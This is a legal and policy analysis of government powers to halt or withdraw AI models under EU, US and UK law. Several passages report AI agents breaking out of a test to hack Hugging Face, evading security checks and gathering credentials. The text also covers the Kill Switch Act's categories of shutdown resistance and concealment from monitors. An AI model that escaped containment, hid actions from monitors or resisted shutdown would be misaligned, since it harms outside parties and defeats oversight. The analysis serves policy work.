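- **Interim measures (EU).** The European Commission may issue a temporary order when there is an urgent "risk of serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, and the provider appears to have infringed the Act.
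- **Article 93 (EU).** Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* (2026), the Commission may request that a provider mitigate a danger once an evaluation of its model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.
- **AI Kill Switch Act (US).** The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders to a developer after determining that a "covered incident" "has occurred".
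- **Amendment NC12 (UK).** The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), which the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled, would allow a minister to shut down AI systems or data centres in an "AI security or operational emergency".

### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Under both European triggers a risk is enough, and nobody has to have been hurt.

The Kill Switch Act covers four kinds of incident, and its threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage applies to only one of them. An incident also counts if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, if it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or if there is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An incident in which a model resisted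 being switched off for ten minutes and harmed nobody could therefore qualify.

Still, a covered incident must be something that has happened, so research showing that a model could disable a power grid would not by itself qualify. Some of the bill's supporters describe it as broader. In the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the part of the bill about the shutdown tools that companies must maintain, not in the clause on government orders.

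NC12 would let a minister act before large-scale harm occurs, but only once a relevant computer network has suffered a "security or operational compromise" that AI caused or contributed to. The compromise must also carry a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The British government has proposed a much lower trigger for a different power in the same bill. An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister tell providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product if the minister considers that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from their use of it. Almost any widely used AI model could meet that description.

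Members of the House of Lords have argued over similar wording in the bill's definitions of an incident. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Neville-Jones proposes replacing events "capable of having" an adverse effect with events "likely to have" one. She would also remove incidents that "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a data centre incident. If an AI agent got into a data centre's cooling controls and left without changing anything, that might well count as an incident under the existing wording but probably not under hers.

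### Whether someone must have broken a rule

Only the EU's interim measures depend on an apparent infringement. This condition may be easier to meet than it seems, because some of the AI Act's duties are very general. For example, providers of the most powerful models must secure the model and its infrastructure, so a serious security failure is some evidence of an infringement. A provider that tested carefully and still missed a flaw would have a better defence. The condition is also useful because it limits the Commission to acting on rules that companies could read in advance.

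The Kill Switch Act and NC12 allow an order without a breach of the rules. That makes sense if the purpose of an order is to stop a danger rather than punish anyone, because a model can become dangerous even if its developer followed every rule.

Article 93 is harder to interpret. It lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate": steps to comply with certain obligations, mitigation of a risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to mitigation. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs firmer evidence to request mitigation than to request the model's withdrawal. A court might avoid this odd result by holding that a withdrawal without comparable evidence could not be "appropriate". But the Commission could adopt the literal reading, and would have a strong incentive to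 do so in an emergency.

### Who judges the evidence

In all four cases, a government body decides first and any court review comes later. The standards of proof differ, and some hardly constrain the decision.

A prima facie breach is enough for interim measures, and the text sets no threshold for how likely the damage must be. Mitigation under Article 93 requires a "substantiated" concern, which rules out acting on a rumour. The concern must also come from an evaluation of the model, which may take longer than an emergency allows.

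NC12 requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that an emergency exists, and a court can examine whether the grounds were reasonable. The government's own amendment requires that the minister "considers" there to be a risk. That is much harder to challenge, though the minister must also consider the direction necessary and proportionate.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security "determines" that an incident has occurred, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the decision. The bill does not specify how sure the Secretary must be. This matters most for concealment, because officials would have to use logs held by the developer to decide whether a system hid something, possibly an "intention".

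### The three incidents under each trigger

The table shows how each trigger applies to the three kinds of incident described earlier: a dangerous flaw in a model that its developer hosts, an escape from a test like the one in July 2026, and a model whose downloaded copies turn out to lose their safeguards after a little extra training. It assumes all of these provisions are in force, though none was in force in June or July.

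| Trigger | Flaw in a hosted model | Escape from a test | Downloaded model loses its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU interim measures | Possibly, if the flaw suggests a breach of duty | Doubtful, because the main model was never on the market | Possibly, if the weakness suggests a breach of duty |
| AI Act Article 93 | Yes for mitigation, after an evaluation; arguably sooner for withdrawal | Doubtful, because the main model was never on the market | Yes for mitigation, after an evaluation; arguably sooner for withdrawal |
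| US AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, until the model causes a covered incident | Disputed, because of the exclusion for testing | Probably not, until a covered incident follows, and only if the developer is covered |
| UK amendment NC12 | No, until the flaw leads to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | No | No, until a copy that a data centre makes widely available causes such a compromise |
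| UK government amendment | Yes, if the flaw puts essential services that use the model at risk | No, because no essential service was using the model | Only where essential services use the model themselves |

The hosted flaw resembles the June incident in which researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the Kill Switch Act as a response to that incident and to future models with "insufficient guardrails". But the bill's list of covered incidents does not include weak guardrails. The government could argue that a user who gets past the safeguards makes the model pursue a goal its developer did not intend, which would be a loss-of-control scenario. If that argument succeeded, however, the government would have grounds for a federal order every time a user got past a chatbot's safeguards.

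Like the EU's reporting duty, both EU triggers are hard to apply to the July escape because the main research model was never on the market. NC12 more clearly does not apply, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services there. It is also hard to see how the breach of Hugging Face posed a catastrophic risk to Britain.

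The Kill Switch Act may not cover a developer that only publishes weights. The bill covers companies that offer their technology through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary could revise by rule which companies and systems the bill covers, taking into account how a developer makes its weights available. But the bill doesn't let the Secretary revise the definition of a covered incident.

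So the triggers work worst for the escape, the only one of the three cases in which an AI system attacked somebody without a person telling it to.

### Does the Kill Switch Act exclude the July breach?

The Kill Switch Act counts an event as a covered incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, so the bill may not apply to the breach its sponsors cited when announcing it.

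The sponsors did not write the exclusion with this case in mind. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

Without the exclusion, the breach would probably qualify. It fell far short of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports investigators' finding that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, which fits the wording on concealment. Loss of control is more debatable. The agents were mostly trying to get answers to the test OpenAI had set them, so one could argue that OpenAI intended their goal, just not their methods. However, OpenAI reports that some agents stopped their own tasks to gather access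 and credentials for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

Restricting the main model to internal use also doesn't seem to exempt it from the bill. A company is covered only if it sells access to some powerful system, as OpenAI does. For such a company, the bill defines covered technology by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, with a threshold of $100 million, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

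HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the OpenAI incident "would fall outside the law entirely" because it happened during a deliberate evaluation. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* says only that it may not qualify.

The text supports excluding it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method. "Other structured testing" must therefore lack at least one of those features, which could be the controlled environment. On this reading, OpenAI's test stopped being red-teaming when the agents got out, but it was still structured testing because the agents were still trying to pass it.

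One argument for including the breach is that the occurrence has to be "outside" the test, and this one was a break-in at a company that had not agreed to take part in any test. Nobody at OpenAI had structured the break-in. A court could also read "other structured testing" in light of the term beside it, so that it covers only similarly contained tests. The Next Web seems to have understood the exemption this way, since it described the exemption as covering red-team tests "in controlled conditions".

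The excluding reading has consequences that are hard to accept. If a test legally continues for as long as the model is still working on it, a model that escaped from a test and killed a hundred people would not have caused a covered incident, and Homeland Security could not use the bill to order the developer to stop it. Congress presumably wants researchers to be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory, but it can allow that without exempting harm the model does to people outside it.

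The sponsors' statements slightly support the "including" reading. In July they said that the bill addressed the breach, and in August Lieu cited models' "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But the July press release also refers to "deployed" models going rogue, and a press release can't change the wording of a statute.

Homeland Security might avoid the question by relying on earlier events. OpenAI says the unauthorised internet use that began in May happened during training runs. Training a model is not obviously the same as testing it. If those agents subverted a monitoring mechanism or altered a safety restriction, a covered incident occurred weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that getting around a restriction is different from altering it.

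The inclusive reading is probably better, mainly because the alternative leads to strange results. But a developer's lawyers could make a respectable case against it while officials were trying to stop a running model. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system reaches anything outside the environment its tester controls.

### How narrow a trigger should be

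A narrow trigger protects companies and their users from a government acting on weak evidence or out of hostility. If the law names an event, such as ten deaths or a refused shutdown command, the developer can dispute whether it happened and a judge can check, whereas a "concern" or a risk that "could arise" leaves little to dispute. The June order against Anthropic lends this worry some support. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the episode showed that the federal government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it.

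The main argument for a broad trigger is that AI incidents can cause harm quickly. The July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, and a power that starts at $100 million in damage may start after the damage is irreversible. The problem is worse for downloadable models, because an order is most useful before the developer publishes the weights. At that point no harm has occurred and perhaps no rule has been broken, so a trigger based on past harm is nearly useless.

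This argument seems stronger for short, limited orders than for long ones. Mistakenly pausing a model for two days on thin evidence is tolerable if the authority must then justify continuing the pause, but withdrawing the model indefinitely on the same evidence is not.

One possible compromise is a capability threshold. The law could declare an emergency when a model is shown to have a specified dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, and its safeguards have failed. This would cover a serious flaw like the one alleged in June even if no one had yet exploited it, and it would not require anyone to have broken a rule. It would probably also cover the July escape, because the models demonstrated such a capability during it.

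But thresholds go out of date quickly. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A threshold that dozens of models have crossed no longer identifies an emergency, and applying it to one company's model but not its rivals' would look arbitrary. Someone also has to detect the crossing, and TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* argues that shutdown powers in general work only if this can be done in real time.

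Governments could instead publish criteria that match the response to the severity of the incident. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes three classes of severity. The lowest calls for measures such as closer monitoring, isolating the system and automatic kill switches, while the highest could justify shutting down power infrastructure. He also separates systems that deliberately resist control from accidents, such as when many systems interact too fast for people to intervene. Accidents suit automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, while a resisting system calls for deliberate escalation.

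His scheme would need adapting to serve as a legal trigger. It covers only catastrophic cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the July breach would not qualify even for the lowest class. It also does not address how to detect and verify an incident, which an official has to do correctly before signing an order.

The Kill Switch Act already contains most of what a graduated trigger would need. It directs the Secretary to consider measures "calibrated to the severity and immediacy" of a credible risk, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, but only in describing the tools companies must build. If Congress moved that language into the clause on emergency orders, a credible risk could justify a brief slowdown or suspension, while a full shutdown would still require that an incident had already occurred. Officials would have to publish what counts as credible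 beforehand. Otherwise, the standard for a slowdown or suspension would be as vague as the wording it was meant to improve on.

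## Interim measures and market withdrawal under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has two ways to take a general-purpose model off the EU market. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request a withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act. Since August 10, it has also been able to order interim measures under an implementing regulation that it wrote itself. An implementing regulation is a lower-ranking law that fills in the details of an act passed by the European Parliament and the Council. Article 93 has the firmer legal basis, but a provider can resist a request for some time. Interim measures look faster, but the Commission may have lacked the authority to give itself this power.

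### The ordinary route: Article 93

A case may begin with a warning from outside the Commission, though the Commission can also act without one. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". According to the Future of Life Institute, at least a simple majority of the panel must support the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. This process would have been too slow for the July attack on Hugging Face, which was over within days. National regulators can also ask the Commission to act, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider.

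It may then evaluate the model, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action (Article 93, AI Act Service Desk). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with competition cases in which a company agrees to change its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement.

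Commitments could be the quickest useful outcome in a real incident. A developer might agree over a weekend to disable a feature or suspend a model for EU customers, and nobody would have to prove a breach first. If the developer later broke its commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

If the dialogue fails, or the AI Office skips it, the Commission can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so their meaning for a model is partly uncertain. For a model offered through an API, withdrawal presumably means that the provider stops serving customers in the EU.

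### If the provider refuses a "request"

A "request" for measures under Article 93 is close to an order, although the word suggests that the provider may decline. As the Future of Life Institute points out, nothing in Article 93 expressly obliges the provider to comply, whereas the Act does expressly require providers to hand over information and give access to a model. But a provider that refuses takes a legal risk, because Article 53(3) imposes a general duty to cooperate with the Commission, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure.

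However, the Commission cannot carry out the withdrawal itself and can only fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, or about eleven days of revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph. A developer that believed the Commission was wrong might risk the fine rather than lose its European customers for months.

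The fine also takes time, and the model could stay on the market in the meantime. The European Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the March draft that PPC Land (2026) described.

Daily penalties would put more pressure on a provider that refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" only once, in a sentence about setting the amount. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, noted that neither the Act nor the draft explained when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final regulation doesn't explain this either. The Commission could presumably repeat its request and fine a second refusal, but the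 Act doesn't address that.

### The urgent route: interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission may "order" interim measures "by decision", so they are binding on the provider. The case must be urgent and there must be a prima facie infringement. Much of the other wording is harder to interpret.

The English text refers to "a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds", which makes little sense because grounds cannot be damaged. The phrase resembles a clause in the EU's general law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), that lets an authority act without a hearing in urgent cases. The drafters seem to have joined that clause to one about serious damage. In the German version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, only harm to health has to be serious, while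 safety requirements and other public interests are separate grounds. On that reading, the Commission could act against a cyber risk without showing that the damage would be serious. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a court would look at the clause's purpose. It would probably require serious damage in every case because the power is exceptional.

Blocking a model from the market is one example of what the Commission may order. It could instead tell a provider to disable one capability or limit a model to vetted customers. Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that the clause also covers models already on sale, but the final text does not do so. The omission probably doesn't matter, because "making available" in EU product law covers every supply of a product, not just the first, so an order to prevent it can stop sales that are already under way.

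A more serious limit is that the Commission may order interim measures only before it opens proceedings for a fine. Uuk calls this "an arbitrary constraint". If a dangerous flaw came to light six months into an investigation, the Commission would have to fall back on an Article 93 request. The limit also gives the Commission a reason to delay proceedings, and the regulation doesn't specify what happens to an existing order once proceedings open.

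Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, though it clearly covers refusing a request under Article 93. If a provider disobeyed an order, the Commission could fine it for the infringement that led to the order. It could also argue that the refusal breached the duty to cooperate, which the Future of Life Institute thinks is probably a ground for a fine by itself. A careful Commission would therefore send the order and a request on the same day, which Article 93 allows because the dialogue that can precede a request is optional.

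### Interim measures in competition law

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission was drafting its procedures by "drawing on precedents". The closest precedent for Article 5(3) is Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on enforcing competition rules.

| | AI models, Article 5(3) | Competition law, Regulation 1/2003 |
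|---|---|---|
| Who created the power | The Commission | The Council |
| Harm | Risk of serious damage | Risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition |
| Evidence | Prima facie infringement | Prima facie infringement |
| Timing | Only before proceedings open | No such limit |
| Duration | Not stated | A specified period, renewable if necessary |
| Penalty for disobeying | Not stated | Up to 10 percent of turnover, and daily penalties |

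Even with these clearer rules, the Commission has used the competition power rarely and slowly. In 2019 it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in its contracts. That was its first such order in 18 years, and it came almost four months after the Commission sent Broadcom its objections. A court suspended the previous order, issued against the data company IMS Health in 2001, after less than six weeks. Neither case involved a danger to life, which would presumably make everyone move faster.

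### Hearing, duration and court review

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models a right to be heard, although Article 5(3) does not mention one. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that extends Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 to these providers. The Commission must therefore state the exact grounds for a decision and tell the provider what remedies it has. It must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and review the decision promptly.

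This is a reasonable arrangement for an emergency, but a provider whose model the Commission had just blocked would have to argue its case knowing the stated reasons but not necessarily the evidence for them. The implementing regulation gives access to the Commission's file only after preliminary findings, which come later.

EU law is less helpful on duration, because it gives the provider no expiry date to rely on. The duty of prompt review applies only if the Commission skipped the hearing. The general EU law principle of proportionality does forbid a measure from going further than necessary, and a ban that ran for years without any proceedings would be hard to call interim.

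A provider can challenge the order in court, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, but has only two months to bring a case before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. Suing does not suspend the order. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the court may suspend it separately if the provider has an arguable case, faces serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and has the balance of interests in its favour. In very urgent cases, the court's president can suspend the order provisionally before hearing the Commission.

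Lost revenue does not usually count as irreparable harm, because a company can claim the money back later. A large developer with many products would therefore struggle to show irreparable harm, while a start-up that sells a single model might be able to show that it would not survive until judgment. Either company would find it difficult to win on the balance of interests if the Commission had credible evidence of a danger to the public.

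### Did the Commission have the power to create this power?

A provider seeking suspension would probably argue first that Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation is invalid. The AI Act does not mention interim measures against general-purpose models. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its basis: Article 92(6), which concerns evaluations of models, and Article 101(6), which requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that takes a model off the market before any such proceedings open does not fit well under either.

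The regulation contains little to justify its provision on interim measures. Its recitals, which should give the reasons for the regulation, do not mention such measures, and neither does the article that defines its scope. Article 5(2) already confirms that the Commission may use its existing powers before opening proceedings, so Article 5(3) has an effect only if it adds something new. In a 2014 judgment on the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may not supplement the law it implements, even on non-essential points.

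The Commission can defend Article 5(3) by analogy with competition law, which also did not mention interim measures until 2004. In its *Camera Care* order of 1980, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could impose them anyway, because its power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective. The power to withdraw an AI model could likewise be ineffective if the Commission can use it only after the damage is done. Uuk defends the clause on similar grounds, calling interim measures "indispensable to credible product safety legislation" and reading it as clarifying that the Commission may act quickly. A committee of member state representatives also approved the regulation, although its approval cannot expand what the Act allows.

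*Camera Care* is weaker support than it first appears. The Commission could already issue binding decisions ordering companies to end infringements of competition law, so an interim order let it do the same kind of thing sooner. Under Article 93 it can only request action. Because it can send that request immediately, it can't easily argue that its powers would be useless without interim measures. Parliament and the Council also amended the AI Act in the same month that the Commission adopted the regulation, giving the AI Office power to order the withdrawal of certain AI systems but leaving Article 93 unchanged.

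The doubt seems serious, though the outcome is hard to predict because EU courts often interpret the Commission's enforcement powers broadly. The deadline for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but a company that receives an order could still contest the regulation's validity when it challenges the order. Sending an Article 93 request alongside the order would also help, since the request would still stand if a court struck down Article 5(3). Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by writing the power into the Act.

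### Older models

Providers of models that reached the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR. Until then, such a provider probably can't commit even a prima facie infringement of the rules for models, so interim measures are probably unavailable. Whether the Commission can already request a withdrawal is less clear, because Article 93, read literally, doesn't require an infringement for that. According to PPC Land, the enforcement powers themselves start in August 2027 for these models.

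Developers replace their leading models often, so a newly discovered danger will usually involve a newer model. The gap matters more for older models that companies have built into products and still depend on.

### Models that never reach the market

Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model has also placed the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute thinks this could also be true of a developer that sells its model only outside the EU, if another company builds the model into a product for European customers, but nobody has confirmed this reading.

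The Commission generally cannot use Article 93 to restrict a model that stays inside the company. It could not have used the article to halt OpenAI's July test of its research model. The wording about preventing a model from being made available would not have applied, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model. The Commission could have requested that OpenAI stop selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, but that would not have ended the test.

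Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If an unreleased model writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, or breaks into another company and copies personal data, the Commission could argue that the exemption no longer applies. That argument would be difficult to make because a recital guides interpretation but cannot override the definition in the Act, which excludes models used for research before release.

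Providers must nevertheless notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission could therefore know about a powerful model for months without being able to stop the company from running it.

### Removing a product instead of the model

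Articles 79 to 81 set out a separate procedure for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or recruitment tools. Under Article 79, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a national regulator that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the regulator can impose a provisional national ban. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice.

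If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other regulators must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the ban is justified, normally within six months of learning of it. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk.

The procedure applies to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach transparency rules and present a risk, according to a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024). For now, the procedure is of little use against a general chatbot with a dangerous flaw, because the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027.

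The AI Office handles most systems that a company has built on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The Digital Omnibus, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the AI Office the powers of a national regulator over these systems. Under Regulation 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024), those powers include ordering a company to withdraw a product or make it inoperable. The AI Office can enforce such an order with daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

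These powers are stronger and clearer than those the Commission has over the underlying model. But withdrawing ChatGPT would leave the same model available through the API to other companies' products, which national regulators mostly supervise. The AI Office must also notify a country's regulator before taking a system off that country's market, although the law sets no waiting period after the notice.

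### Dialogue first

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office had held such dialogues with providers for a year before August and expected to continue or intensify them.

This may suit incidents in which the developer is as worried as the regulator. It also reflects the Commission's limited capacity. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the Commission have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To order a model's withdrawal, officials would have to judge a technical danger within days, and the company would have far more engineers than they do.

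The publicly known contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic over their 2026 incidents were private notifications and a report, not orders. This record may be incomplete, because the rules for general-purpose models do not require the Commission to publish requests or interim measures. The Commission could have privately asked a provider to restrict a model, though customers would soon notice a full withdrawal. For AI systems, however, the AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments.

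## Urgency procedures in data protection, platform and aviation law

Regulators had used data protection law to stop AI services before the AI Act created its own powers to do so. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, and it has issued similar orders against two other chatbots. The EU's platform law contains comparable powers, but nobody seems to have used them on an AI service. Aviation regulators have a much longer record of stopping products quickly, including the worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

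### Article 66 of the GDPR

A company that handles personal data across the European Union normally answers to one lead authority, the data protection regulator in the country where it has its main European office. Regulators elsewhere must work through that authority unless they use Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets them act alone in their own countries for up to three months. A regulator that wants longer-lasting measures can ask the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, for an urgent binding decision.

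Regulators have rarely used this procedure, with mixed results. On May 10, 2021, according to JD Supra, Hamburg's regulator provisionally banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The Board did not think the case was urgent and refused to order final measures, so the ban lapsed after three months. Norway's regulator was more successful. It banned Meta's targeted advertising in the summer of 2023, and that October the Board decided that the ban should cover the whole European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

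Article 66 of the GDPR only sets aside the duty to coordinate. The power to stop a service comes from Article 58(2)(f), which lets a regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A company with no European office has no lead authority, so any national regulator can use Article 58 directly, and the three-month cap does not apply.

### Italy's orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

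The Italian regulator, the Garante, first did this to Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. On February 2, 2023, it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, because the app had no real age checks and posed risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante suspended the order that June in return for changes to the service. It fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, more than two years after the urgent order.

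The ChatGPT order followed a data breach at OpenAI on March 20, 2023. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator's president signed it alone on March 30, under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the other members ratified it on April 8. The breach prompted the order, but the grounds also included inaccurate answers about real people and the lack of any age filter, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

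The order formally limited only the processing of personal data, but in practice it was a stop order, because a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate.

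On April 11 the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by April 30 to have the limit suspended, and the service returned on April 28. OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and given Europeans a form to refuse to let their data be used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. These changes were a reasonable response to a privacy complaint, but they did not make the model itself safer.

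The Garante's order against DeepSeek was faster still. It came on January 30, 2025, two days after the regulator had asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot for information. Garante Privacy (2026) reports that the chatbot had been downloaded millions of times within a few days. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which left little room for negotiation. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, and the order did not affect copies on other people's computers.

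### What the Rome court decided

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run an information campaign the regulator had ordered in April 2023. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the urgent order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's European base on February 15, 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, even though it had lawfully opened the case and the alleged violations were older.

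The ruling did not cover the urgent order of 2023. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* that the court also did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The Garante could probably not repeat its 2023 order against ChatGPT today. The court mentioned Article 66 of the GDPR as one of the few exceptions that let a regulator act outside the lead authority's control, and found that none of them applied to the fine. For a new order, the Garante would therefore have to show exceptional circumstances, and the order would expire within three months. Most large developers can also bring themselves under a lead authority by opening a European office, and on the court's reasoning they can do so while an investigation is already under way.

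### Ireland's court action over Grok

The lead authority can also act urgently. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X, the social network that was using European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. If the regulator sees an urgent need, it can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act. Unlike in Italy, a judge must approve the measure before it takes effect.

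On August 8, 2024, before any court ruling, X agreed to suspend its use of posts that it had processed between May 7 and August 1, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The regulator later said it had also gone to court on August 8, but The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported that day that the court action had begun days earlier. Either way, the court stage was quick, but the regulator took much longer to reach it, and by then X had been processing the posts for about twelve weeks.

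On September 4 X made its undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case. According to the Data Protection Commission (2024), no lead authority had taken such action before. Because X settled, the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful or how urgent a case must be. The undertaking covered the data from those twelve weeks, and Grok stayed online. If X had already trained a model on the posts, a promise to stop using them would not have removed what the model had learned.

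### Crisis powers in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has two emergency provisions. Both apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI model available through an API is neither, but Grok comes under the Act because X has built it into its platform.

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act sets out a crisis response mechanism. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article, which defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to "a serious threat to public security or public health" in the EU or significant parts of it. The European Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it. It can then require a platform to assess how the platform contributes to the threat, take measures to limit that contribution and report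 back. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses the measures. If they don't work, the Commission can require the platform to review them, but the article doesn't let it order a platform to switch off a particular feature. Article 36 is therefore poorly suited to stopping an AI system whose owner wants to keep it running.

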